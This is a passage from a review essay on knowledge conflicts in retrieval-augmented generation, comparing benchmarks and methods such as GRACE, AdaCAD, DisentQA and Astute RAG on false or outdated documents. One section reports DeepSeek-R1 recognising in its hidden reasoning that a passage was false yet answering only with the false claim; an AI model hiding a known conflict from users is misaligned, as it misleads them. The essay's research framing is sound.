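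The test may be somewhat unfair to Astute RAG, whose grouping step works best with many separate passages. A short list of database facts gives it little to group. Pham Van and Tran were also promoting a competing method. But the same caution appeared on ClashEval, whose documents are ordinary passages. With Qwen, Astute RAG equalled their method when 89% of the documents had been altered but fell behind once a quarter were unaltered, and they conclude that it "distrusts every document".

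Their own method also draws on the model's memory, and it failed where that memory was poor. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the single prompt. A tenant with the right statute would have been better served by a model that answered only from the statute.

### Resisting only on well-established facts

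Defenders of this view can reply that a model should overrule a document only on well-established facts. It would reject glue as a pizza ingredient and 1899 as the tower's opening year, but accept the ticket price, the leave policy and last week's election result. This answers most of the objection, but the rule is hard for a model to follow.

To give the true answer whether or not a document is correct, a model needs confidence that rises and falls with its accuracy. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the trivia questions correctly but only 30% of the questions on obscure subjects. Keeping its own answers when documents contradicted them would have been sensible for many of the trivia questions but a bad policy for the obscure ones. ClashEval, by Wu, Wu and Zou, examines this relationship between confidence and accuracy.

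The model also has to judge a fact's *mutability*, meaning how likely the fact is to change. It can't rely on its confidence alone, because it may have read the old ticket price hundreds of times and be as sure of it as of the opening year. Medical advice is especially hard to judge, because much of it looks settled until a guideline changes. A model that rejects cold milk as a treatment for internal bleeding should still accept a dose that the authorities revised last month.

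To give the true answer, the model has to use what it knows while a false document is in the prompt, which is hard. Pham Van and Tran took questions that their models answered correctly without a context and added false facts. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge and stated that neither source was automatically right. Qwen gave the true answer only 8.2% of the time, and Llama 12.0%. When Pham Van and Tran's method had the models write down what they knew before answering, the figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. This supports the first step of Astute RAG, though both models still often failed on questions they had answered correctly without the false facts.

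Finally, the model has to judge each claim separately, since one document can contain facts of every kind. A discharge note records the patient's diagnosis, test results and prescriptions, which the model can't know and has to accept. The next line may recommend cold milk, which the model should question. Limiting the view to well-established facts would protect a patient here only if the model counts the danger of treating internal bleeding at home as one of them. It would protect less against the advice to avoid citrus before a laboratory test, because a model is unlikely to have learned anything firm about that.

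## The view that the model should weigh the document against its own knowledge

The third view is that the model should, in each conflict, give whichever answer it estimates is more likely to be right, because no fixed rule gets both the brochure's opening year and its ticket price right. Pham Van and Tran argue for this view in the most detail, with some probability theory, a benchmark and a working system.

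### The odds that the document is right

Suppose the brochure and the model give different years, and assume that exactly one of them is right. Let D mean that the document is right, M that the model is right, and E the evidence available, such as how consistently the model repeats its answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) · P(D) / P(E)

P(M | E) = P(E | M) · P(M) / P(E)

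Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(D | E) / P(M | E)] = log [P(D) / P(M)] + log [P(E | D) / P(E | M)]

The left side is the log posterior odds that the document rather than the model is right. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which depend on how often the document is right in such conflicts. The second term is the log likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence is more likely when the document is right than when the model is.

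In an example with invented numbers, documents are right in 80% of such conflicts, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in the document's favor. Asked ten times without the brochure, the model answers 1889 every time, which is ten times more likely if the model is right. The odds become 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, so the document has a 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, chance of being right. The model should therefore answer 1889, even though documents are usually right in such conflicts.

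A model can, however, repeat an old ticket price as consistently as a current one, so its consistency isn't evidence either way and the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of the brochure, and the model should give the brochure's price.

The prior covers only conflicts, so it isn't the share of documents that are right. Suppose 95% of documents are right, and that the model's errors are independent of theirs. Among conflicts where exactly one of the two is right, the document's share depends heavily on the model:

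| Model's closed-book accuracy | Document right, model wrong | Document wrong, model right | Conflicts the document wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% of questions | 0.5% | 99% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.95% | 4.95% | 16% |

The same collection of documents should therefore win nearly every conflict with an ignorant model and lose most conflicts with a very knowledgeable one.

Both answers can be wrong, as when the brochure gives 1899 and the model 1887. Pham Van and Tran therefore let the system decline to answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, so an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of 2q − 1. The system should answer only if q is above one half. It needs a probability for each answer to apply this rule, because a ranking would show only which answer is more likely to be right.

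### Why a fixed rule's score is a straight line

Among conflicts where exactly one source is right, the document is right in some share p. A program that always follows the document scores 1 when the document is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 2p − 1. A program that never follows it averages 1 − 2p, so both averages are linear in p.

A fixed rule can also use evidence. Suppose a program keeps the model's answer if that answer is steady and otherwise takes the document's. The model's answer is steady in 80% of cases when it is right and 8% when it is wrong, the same ten-to-one ratio as before. When the document is right, the program is right 92% of the time and scores 0.84. When the document is wrong, the program is right 80% of the time and scores 0.60. Its average score is 0.84p + 0.60(1 − p), which is also a straight line.

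| Share of conflicts the document wins | Always follow | Never follow | Follow unless the model is steady | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The best score at each value of p lies on the "never follow" line up to about 18%, on the steadiness line from there to about 91%, and on the "always follow" line above that. The resulting curve is convex because the maximum of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. Each fixed rule achieves the best score over part of the range and falls below it elsewhere, so only a system that knows p can achieve it throughout. Pham Van and Tran prove this for fixed rules in general, assuming that deployments differ only in how often their documents are right.

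The result weakens the first two views less than it may seem. If the staff handbook is right in 99% of its conflicts with the model, always following it is the best of the three rules and requires no calculation. A fixed rule causes trouble when p is unknown or varies by question, as it does for the brochure, which is far more reliable on prices than on history.

### The size of a disagreement

The strength of the disagreement between a document and a model does not necessarily show which to trust. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses it to set the strength of context-aware decoding, which amplifies whatever the document changed in the model's predictions. With a fixed strength, context-aware decoding often spoils answers on which the document and the model agree. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on one set of trivia questions fell from 90.2% to 54.6%.

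AdaCAD sets the strength at each token to the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the model's predictions with and without the document. The calculation averages the two probability distributions, measures how far each is from that average, and takes the mean of those distances. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they do not overlap.

Wang and colleagues treat a large divergence as a reason to rely more on the document. In their example, the number of Summer Olympics hosted by France is three in a text from July 2024 but two according to a model whose knowledge ends in September 2022. Across six sets of questions and several Llama and Mistral models, AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding by 2.4 points on average and the fixed-strength method by 14.2. But the answer key in these tests nearly always agreed with the document, so a method could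 lose few points for trusting a document too much. In one set, NQ-Swap, the answer marked correct is a false name planted in the document.

A false document can produce as large a divergence as a true one. In the earlier decoding example, the model gives 1889 a 95% chance without the brochure, and the brochure raises the probability of 1899 from 5% to 62%. The divergence is 0.21, and AdaCAD raises the probability of 1899 further, to about 78%. If the same percentages described the old and new ticket prices, the divergence would be the same, and AdaCAD would also raise the probability of the new price to about 78%. The adjustment would help with the price because the document is right about it, but it does harm with the year because the document is wrong.

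*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) writes methods of this type as one formula:

new probability ∝ (probability without the document)^(1 − t) × (probability with the document)^t

Here t = 0 ignores the document, t = 1 is ordinary decoding with the document in the prompt, and values in between give the model's memory extra weight. Context-aware decoding and AdaCAD both use t = 1 + a, where the strength a is never negative, so they can add varying amounts of weight to the document but none to memory.

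Newer methods have only partly moved away from this. The method in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) predicts whether a conflict exists and, if so, strengthens the document's influence. *CoCoA* (2025) aims to avoid relying too heavily on either source, and also compares how uncertain the model is with and without the document. This comparison treats the two sources differently, so it could in principle help show which one is right.

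### Testing fixed rules on GRACE

The Wikidata questions with which Pham Van and Tran measured the harm from false context belong to their benchmark, GRACE, which has four versions of the facts for each question. For the question of which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital, the versions would be:

- **Clean:** the facts include the right answer, Victoria.
- **Broken:** the fact that gives the answer is missing.
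- **Wrong branch:** the facts name Western Australia instead of Victoria.
- **Competing:** the facts include both states.

They ran thirteen methods on 675 questions in all four versions, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the methods, including AdaCAD, ran only on Llama. The scores below are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The *plain reader* is a single prompt that lets the model use both sources and treats neither as automatically right. Self-consistency samples several answers and has the model pick the most consistent one. GenRead ignores the supplied facts and answers from a passage that the model writes itself.

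| Model | Method | All | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Plain reader | 22.6 | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen | Self-consistency | 29.4 | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen | GenRead | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Qwen | Pham Van and Tran's method | 45.3 | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama | Plain reader | 27.5 | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
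| Llama | Context-aware decoding | 16.3 | 60.3 | 35.6 | −45.5 | 14.7 |
| Llama | AdaCAD | 15.0 | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama | Pham Van and Tran's method | 35.0 | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 |

No existing method, including Astute RAG, did well on both clean and wrong-branch facts. Pham Van and Tran present this trade-off as a prediction of their theory, but the theory predicts only that each rule's score is a straight line. A line can be high at both ends, as the invented steadiness rule shows. GRACE shows only that the tested methods score better on one kind of fact than the other.

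With Llama, AdaCAD scored best of any method on clean facts and among the worst on wrong-branch facts. The cause is clearest in the 267 wrong-branch cases where Llama had answered correctly without any facts. The plain reader gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of them, context-aware decoding in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. Each was right in only 11–13%. The plain reader mostly declined to answer, and amplifying the false fact turned many of those refusals into errors.

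Pham Van and Tran also checked whether the divergence depends on which source is right. On wrong-branch facts, AdaCAD's strength at the first token averaged 0.345 when Llama's own answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. But the facts were false in both groups, and the odds equation requires comparing cases where the facts would mislead the model with cases where they would correct it. For the same questions, the average was 0.335 with wrong-branch facts and 0.284 with clean ones. The divergence is therefore weakly associated with false facts, and AdaCAD gives the facts more weight as the divergence grows.

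### Notes, confidence and a stated prior

The method that Pham Van and Tran propose supplies both terms of the equation. For the brochure it would work like this:

1. The model sees the question and the brochure's facts, and writes up to eight short notes on what it knows, such as "the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889". A note may confirm a fact, contradict it, add something or connect two facts. The system repeats this six times and counts how many runs produce each note.
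2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, and the system words the note to match, from "I am confident" to "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the brochure's facts, the notes and the plain reader's answer. It states what the brochure says, what it knows itself, and whether the two conflict.
4. A trained classifier, the *selector*, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.
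5. The system adjusts the brochure's answer for a prior that the operator has stated, and answers only if the best candidate is above 50%.

The selector learned from data in which one context in four was clean, so its built-in prior is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the operator states a prior of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, Step 5 multiplies the odds of the document's answer by 12. An answer that the selector had put at 40% rises to 89%.

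For the notes that matter most, the wording in step 2 is more confident than the estimates. The formula rewards a useful true note twice as much as it penalises a false one, so the system words a useful note with a 50% chance of being true as if it had a 67% chance.

The method scored 45.3 on GRACE with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. Most of the gain came from the notes. Without them, the scores fell to 23.6 and 20.6, no real improvement on the plain reader. Wording every note with full confidence lowered the score by 7 points with Qwen and 9 with Llama, and removing the selector lowered it by 10 and 9.

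The prior contributed much less than the notes, despite the paper's title, which says that conflicts "need a prior, not a rule". Any stated prior between 10% and 50% gave nearly the same overall score. With the prior fixed at 25%, the method is itself a rule. The clean and wrong-branch scores imply that this version would still beat every existing method as long as fewer than about 91% of contexts were right with Qwen, or 86% with Llama. Adjusting the prior matters mainly above those shares, but many well-kept document collections are probably in that range.

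Pham Van and Tran also developed the method on GRACE, and they treat the scores there as an upper limit on what to expect on other data. The method is slow as well, taking about a dozen model calls and 5.2 seconds per question with Qwen, compared with 0.07 seconds for the plain reader.

### Situated faithfulness

Huang and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that a model should weigh the two sources, which they called *situated faithfulness*. A model has this property if it compares its confidence in its own knowledge with its confidence in the context, and so gives the right answer whether or not the context is correct. They tested two ways of choosing between the sources on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, all of which are now old.

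In *self-guided* reasoning, the prompt includes a warning that the context may be wrong, and the model decides which answer to give. In one version, the model first gives its own answer and the context's answer separately, then discusses how far to trust each. In *rule-based* reasoning, a program makes the decision. The most successful rule kept the model's answer if its confidence passed a threshold, and otherwise used the context's answer.

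The overall score averages accuracy with correct contexts and accuracy with incorrect ones. Self-guided reasoning worked best for the two GPT models and raised GPT-4o's score by up to 24.2 points over just adding the context to the prompt. Llama-3-8B scored higher with the threshold rule (58.7%) than with the two-answer version of self-guided reasoning (53.5%). In one case, Llama-3-8B correctly recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but then accepted a false passage in which a man of that name was mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years, because the passage was detailed.

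Huang and colleagues then trained Llama to prefer its own explanations for the right source over its own explanations for the wrong one. To collect each pair, they told the model truthfully which source was right and had it explain why, then told it that the wrong source was right and had it explain that. After this training, Llama's score rose to 62.4%, and it answered Chicago.

Averaging a method's accuracy with correct documents and its accuracy with incorrect ones equally assumes that half of all documents are right. A different share can change which method scores higher. On questions paired with correct sources or mistaken Reddit posts, GPT-4o mini with self-guided reasoning answered 92.0% correctly when the context was correct and 73.9% when it was incorrect. With the context simply added to the prompt, it answered 96.0% and 12.5% correctly. Self-guided reasoning is therefore more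 accurate overall unless more than about 94% of documents are right. On FreshQA, which includes many questions whose answers change over time, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 77%. Checking a document against the model's memory is less useful when that memory may be out of date.

The threshold rule also weakens a claim by Pham Van and Tran that no existing method keeps a prior. A higher threshold makes the program use the document more often, much as a higher prior would. Huang and colleagues note that the threshold can be tuned on sample questions. If the sample has the same share of correct documents as the deployment, tuning accounts for that share without anyone having to state it.

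### Who supplies the prior

In Pham Van and Tran's system, the operator states the prior. A company could check a sample of its files, but that would give the share of all documents that are right, and the table above shows how far this can differ from the share that are right when they conflict with the model. To estimate the second share directly, the company would have to collect conflicts and find out whether the document or the model was right in each. A person who pastes a brochure into a chat has no such data, and a search engine retrieves pages that range from official statistics to jokes.

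Pham Van and Tran leave estimating the prior from ordinary use to future work. They suggest 0.25 for unchecked contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and 0.9 or more for curated ones. A probability of 0.5 is oddly low for a mostly reliable source, so these numbers seem to set how cautious the system should be rather than report how often each kind of context is right.

A wrong prior can reverse the answer. Suppose documents are right in 98% of conflicts in the invented example, but the operator states 80%. The system gives the brochure a 29% chance of being right and rejects it. With the true prior, the odds are 49 × 1/10 = 4.9, so the brochure has an 83% chance. On GRACE, the Qwen system with a stated prior of 99% repeated false facts about as often as the plain reader and scored −63.7 on the wrong-branch version. With a stated prior of 25%, it scored 6 points below the plain reader on clean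 facts.

Using a single prior for a whole collection also ignores the fact that some facts change more often than others. On questions about organisations, such as who owns or runs them, the Qwen system scored 16.1 points below the plain reader when the supplied facts were right. The sample had only 56 questions, but Pham Van and Tran plausibly suggest that the system sometimes chose an outdated memory over the supplied facts. They recommend a prior of at least 0.9 for prices, laws and news. The equation would allow separate priors for the brochure's history and its prices, but someone would have to estimate both, and the system would have to identify which kind of fact a question is about.

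The evidence term can fail even if the prior is right. In one case, all six runs named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser. The correct answer was Niko Tinbergen, and nothing in the model's behaviour revealed the error. The selector's probabilities also became unreliable on new material. When Pham Van and Tran applied the selector to ClashEval's ordinary passages, it gave Llama's answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were. GenRead scored better there with Llama by ignoring the documents and declining to answer 62% of the questions.

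### When the model has little to add

Weighing two sources helps only if the model is sometimes right when the document is wrong. Otherwise, the system can at best follow the document or decline to answer, and each extra step can introduce errors. On the housing-law questions, where Qwen's own answers were mostly wrong, raising the stated prior from 25% to 99% improved the score from 2.0 to 8.8, still below the plain reader's 11.4. On another set of questions, where the facts were right and closed-book knowledge was poor, the method and the plain reader scored about the same with both models. The same applies to company files and recent events, where the first view's simple rule takes less computation and works at least as well.

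It is unclear whether the gains extend to larger models. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is far from the largest available in 2026. The improvement over the best existing method was also more than twice as large with Qwen as with Llama, so its size depends on the model.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, provide some evidence from commercial models. They prompted each model to state the context's answer and its own, identify the claim on which the two conflict, and then decide. On 2,250 questions with altered passages, this raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%. A plain instruction to override the context where it contradicts established facts produced about two thirds of that gain, raising accuracy to 73.5%. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus improved by only 2 to 5 points.

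These figures probably overstate how much came from the model's memory. Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly without a passage. It did better with the altered passages, so many of them must still have contained clues to the right answer. Chen and colleagues also asked for the model's own answer while showing it the passage, which may have influenced that answer.

The argument about fixed rules is arithmetic and holds for a model of any size, but the benefit of weighing the document against memory is harder to predict. A larger model knows more, so it should be right in more of its conflicts with documents, which makes its memory more worth consulting. But GPT-4o improved greatly when a prompt only warned it that the context might be wrong, so a stronger model may need little of the notes and selectors that helped Qwen and Llama.

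## The view that the model should report the disagreement

A model that follows this view answers the question about the Eiffel Tower with "The brochure gives 1899, but the usual date is 1889." The model doesn't have to know whether the pupil or the editor at the tourist office is asking, because the answer is useful to both. The pupil gets the right year for the essay, and the editor learns what the brochure contains and that it needs correcting.

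The model can handle the ticket price the same way, by giving the brochure's price and adding that it learned a lower one, which may be out of date. If either source is right, the reply contains the right answer, and no rule that picks a single source can guarantee that. But a reply that only lists two answers also does this, and it leaves the user to guess between them. Calling one date "the usual date" helps the pupil more than a bare list would.

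### Two answers from one model

*DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to give two answers to every question, one from the supplied passage and one from its parametric knowledge. A system could then tell the user, "According to this external source, the answer is A," and add the model's own answer, B.

They fine-tuned T5, an older model that they used in a version with 11 billion parameters, on questions that people had typed into Google. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the training examples were:

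| Passage | Answer from the passage | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original text about Ukraine's borders | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same text with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| No text | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| An unrelated text about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The model needed the full mixture to learn the difference. It gave the same answer twice for 18% of counterfactual passages after training on the full mixture, 92% after training without the empty and unrelated passages, and almost 100% after training without the counterfactual passages.

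Even then, one answer sometimes influenced the other. When a passage credited Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud with founding psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both the passage's answer and its own. When another passage replaced Johnny Depp with Ben Savage as the star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the model gave Depp for both. In each case, a user would have seen agreement although the passage was false. The model's own answer shouldn't depend on the passage, but it was right for 31% of questions with no passage and 45% with a counterfactual one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use hints in the altered text.

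These scores are out of date, since current assistants can give two answers on request without special training. The document can still leak into the model's "own" answer whenever it is in the prompt. A system can avoid this by getting that answer without the document, but this takes an extra call to the model.

### Finding the conflict

A year later, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, proposed that a model should do three things:

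1. Detect that the document conflicts with what it knows.
2. Locate the piece of information in dispute.
3. Give a separate answer for each source.

With the brochure, the model would detect a conflict, trace it to the opening year, and give both answers, 1899 from the brochure and 1889 from memory. Tracing the conflict matters because users often ask about something else, such as when the tower closes tonight, and then have little use for a warning about the year it opened.

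Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. They had it write a 50-word description of each of about 9,000 subjects, then altered the descriptions by swapping a name, date or number, or by replacing the subject with another from the same field. When asked whether a description conflicted with the model's own knowledge, it detected only 14% of the altered ones. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 64%. Even with their best prompt, it correctly gave both the description's answer and its own only 57% of the time.

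Proponents of this view argue that the model should return both answers and let the user choose. This makes sense when the user has information the model lacks, such as when a brochure was printed. It makes much less sense for a patient whose discharge note recommends cold milk for internal bleeding, because a neutral list of two options could be dangerous. The model should say that the note appears to be wrong and that the bleeding needs emergency care.

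Reporting the disagreement takes some of the judgement that the second and third views require, but a mistake does less damage because the user can still see the document's answer. If the model wrongly doubts the new ticket price, for example, the user still has that price.

### Conflicts that never reach the answer

A model may detect a conflict without mentioning it. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 100 of the Google questions and had GPT-4o mini write a false passage and a matching false answer for each.

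One question was where to cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, and the passage put the crossing at Oslo. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the correct latitudes, about 66°33′ north for the circle and about 59°55′ for Oslo, and placed the real crossing in the area of the Saltfjellet mountains. The reasoning then treated the question as being about the passage, and the final answer was only "Oslo".

The test counted how often a reply contained the expected answer:

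| Model | True passage, true answer | False passage, false answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training | 69% | 78% |

The reasoning therefore made almost no difference to how often the model repeated a false passage. The higher figures for false passages don't show that the model is more likely to repeat a passage because it is false. With 100 questions, a gap of eight or nine points could be chance, and the answers GPT-4o mini wrote for its own passages may have been easier to match word for word.

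The 78% figure also doesn't measure how often the model hid the conflict, because a reply such as "The passage puts it at Oslo, but the real crossing is near Saltfjellet" would count as containing the false answer, even though it reports the disagreement, as the model should under the fourth view. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 recognizes conflicts and chooses to follow the user's text, but they support this with examples and don't count how often it happens.

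In the Oslo case, the model's reasoning already contained everything a good report needed. A user who read that reasoning could have caught the error, but many users never see it. OpenAI (2025) states in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that users see the reasoning of some models only in summary, if at all.

Newer work on contradictions within a supplied text provides some evidence of a similar gap. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples and found that they still fell short in resolving the contradictions, although their internal activity showed "latent awareness" of them.

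### Asking a model where its answer came from

A user who receives only "1899" might ask afterwards whether the year came from the brochure or from the model's knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines how a model answers that question, using one-sentence documents and 155 simple facts, such as capitals and who wrote a particular book. They tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

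The researchers prompted each model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew. After the model answered, they asked it to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". In most conditions, the answer and the reported source were both as expected in 92–100% of runs. The exception was OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant documents, at 81–82%, mainly because it refused to answer. However, the task was easy, because the source is obvious when a document states that the capital of France is Tokyo and the model has just answered "Tokyo".

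One possible explanation is that the model rereads the document and checks whether it matches the answer. To test this, Afendulev and colleagues edited the model's working memory. As a model processes text, it stores lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and draws on them when it processes later tokens. This store is the *KV cache*. The edits came after the model had answered but before the question about the source:

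- **Changing the document.** The model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the stored document or replaced it with a sentence about Canada's capital, and kept the stored question and answer. All four models still reported "context" every time, even though they could quote the replacement sentence.
- **Transplanting the question and answer.** In two runs, the model answered "Paris", once after a document naming Paris and once after a sentence about snow. The researchers copied the stored question and answer from the first run into the second. The words in the second run stayed the same, but its report changed from "knowledge" to "context". The opposite transplant reversed the report too, and both worked every time on all four models.

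With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, 97–100% of reports followed the transplant. The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering, not on a fresh comparison with the document. This counts in the report's favour, because it means the model isn't just making up a plausible story when asked.

The researchers kept only runs in which the original answer and report were as expected, so the 100% figures don't mean that such reports are always accurate. It is also unclear what the model stored. When the document names Paris as the capital and the model already knows this, the expected report is "context", but the model could have used either source. The stored information may show only that a relevant document was available. A user can check 1899 against the brochure and 1889 against an encyclopedia, but has no similar way to check a model's account of where its answer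 came from.

### What OpenAI's rules support

The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 includes passages that support at least three of the four views. It tells models to obey developers' instructions unless a rule with higher authority overrides them. A company can therefore require a model to answer only from its staff handbook, which supports the first view.

OpenAI's aim of reducing factual errors, which it illustrates with wrong medication doses, supports the second view. OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. A model that repeated the advice about cold milk without comment would break that promise.

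To limit the harm from errors, OpenAI also wants models to express uncertainty and give users what they need "to make their own informed decisions". This comes closest to the fourth view and resembles Wang and colleagues' reason for returning both answers. OpenAI's document also recommends asking clarifying questions when the right action depends on the user's intent. A model could ask whether the user wants the brochure's date or the real one, although giving both in a sentence is usually quicker.

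The Model Spec gives quoted text, web pages and the output of other programs "no authority", but this rule concerns instructions. If the brochure contained an order to ignore the user, the model should disregard it. The rule doesn't settle whether the model should believe that the tower opened in 1899, because that claim isn't an order.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how well they follow it. The rules are evidence of what the company wants, but a model may still repeat 1899 without comment.

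### The costs of reporting

A model can point out one wrong date in a few words, but if it questioned twenty details while summarizing a long document, the summary would be hard to find among the objections. It could instead mention only the conflicts that affect what the user asked for and perhaps put the rest in a note at the end, though an editor would want the whole list.

False alarms are a more serious cost, especially if conflicts are rare. Besides asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step, Wang and colleagues tried a longer prompt that made it check each sentence separately. This detected 73% of the altered descriptions instead of 64%, but 11% of its alarms were false, compared with 0.2%. Assuming that the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered descriptions, as its design suggests, the same error rates would give these results for 1,000 documents of which 50 contain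 a conflict:

| Prompt | Conflicts detected | Conflicts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 32 | 18 | 1 |
| Check each sentence | 36 | 14 | 83 |

The longer prompt would find about four more conflicts but would also raise about 80 more false alarms. Current models should make fewer errors of both kinds, but most of their alarms could still be false if nearly all the documents are fine.

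A model can also detect a real conflict in which the document is right, as with the ticket price. Defenders of this view can reply that an unnecessary warning does less harm than a wrong correction. Suppose acting on a false document is 20 times as bad as having to check it. A warning is then worthwhile whenever the document has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, whereas replacing the document's answer with the model's makes sense only if the model's is more likely to be right. This reasoning holds only if users check every warning, and they may stop after a few pointless ones. They may also assume that a document without a warning is correct, even though both prompts missed many conflicts.

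Some output formats leave no room to report a disagreement. OpenAI notes that output used by another program typically has to follow a precise format. A program that expects a four-digit year may fail if it receives a sentence containing two. The developer can add a field for the second answer, much as DisentQA labelled its two answers separately, but must do so in advance. If there is only one field, the model has to choose between 1899 and 1889, and it needs a rule from one of the other three views to do so.

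A report is also useless if nobody reads it. Suppose a company uses a model to copy opening years from 1,000 brochures into a database. OpenAI points out that a model in such a system can't know whether there is an end user, so it may not be able to tell that nobody will read its warnings. The company could have the system hold back every record with a conflict until an employee has checked it. At the error rates in the table, the employee would have to check 33 records with the step-by-step prompt or 119 with the longer one, which is manageable if checking them is part of someone's job. Otherwise the warnings stay unread in a log and the brochures' dates, including 1899, go into the database.

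## Whether well-written false passages persuade models

If a model usually answers from its documents, its risk of repeating false claims depends on what makes it accept a document. A model that accepts coherent passages and ignores garbled ones will avoid many errors as long as false passages tend to be garbled. But language models write fluent text whether or not it is true, so coherent false passages are now easy to produce.

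Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 brochures give a wrong opening year, and that 95% of the correct brochures are coherent. If 30% of the wrong brochures are coherent, a model that accepts only coherent brochures will accept 855 correct ones and 30 wrong ones, so about 3% of what it accepts is wrong. If 95% of the wrong brochures are coherent too, 10% of what it accepts is wrong, the same as if it had accepted every brochure, so coherence is no longer evidence that a brochure is correct.

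### Swapping a single name

Early experiments suggested that models kept the answers they had learned in training even when a passage contradicted them. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made false passages by *entity substitution*, which replaces every mention of the answer with another name of the same kind. They took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

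Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 either on questions people had typed into Google or on questions about news articles. They then tested it only on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. After the swap, T5 rarely gave the new name more than half the time. It gave the old name up to 20% of the time after training on the Google questions and up to 75% after training on the news questions. The remaining answers matched neither name and were usually wrong.

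To compare models, they used the *memorization ratio*:

memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

On questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

Much of this reliance on memory came from the fine-tuning. In one comparison, the ratio was 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% for other new questions. T5 had also trained on passages that a search system retrieved. Some of them didn't contain the answer, so relying on memory could help it during training. Training on passages that always contained the answer lowered the ratio. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the 27.1% ratio to 1.9%.

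Other early models followed swapped passages more readily. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model that reads many passages at once and found a memorization ratio of only 2–15% when every passage had been altered. FLAN-T5 XXL also gave the planted name most of the time on NQ-Swap.

T5 was less likely to accept obvious nonsense. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, as if the brochure said the tower opened in "the United Nations", T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. It seldom did so on questions with unfamiliar answers, so rejecting nonsense also depended on what T5 had memorized.

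### Writing a whole passage around the false answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models rejected swapped passages because the swaps made the text incoherent. They tested eight models from 2023 on swapped passages and on *generated counter-evidence*, passages that a language model writes from scratch to support a chosen answer.

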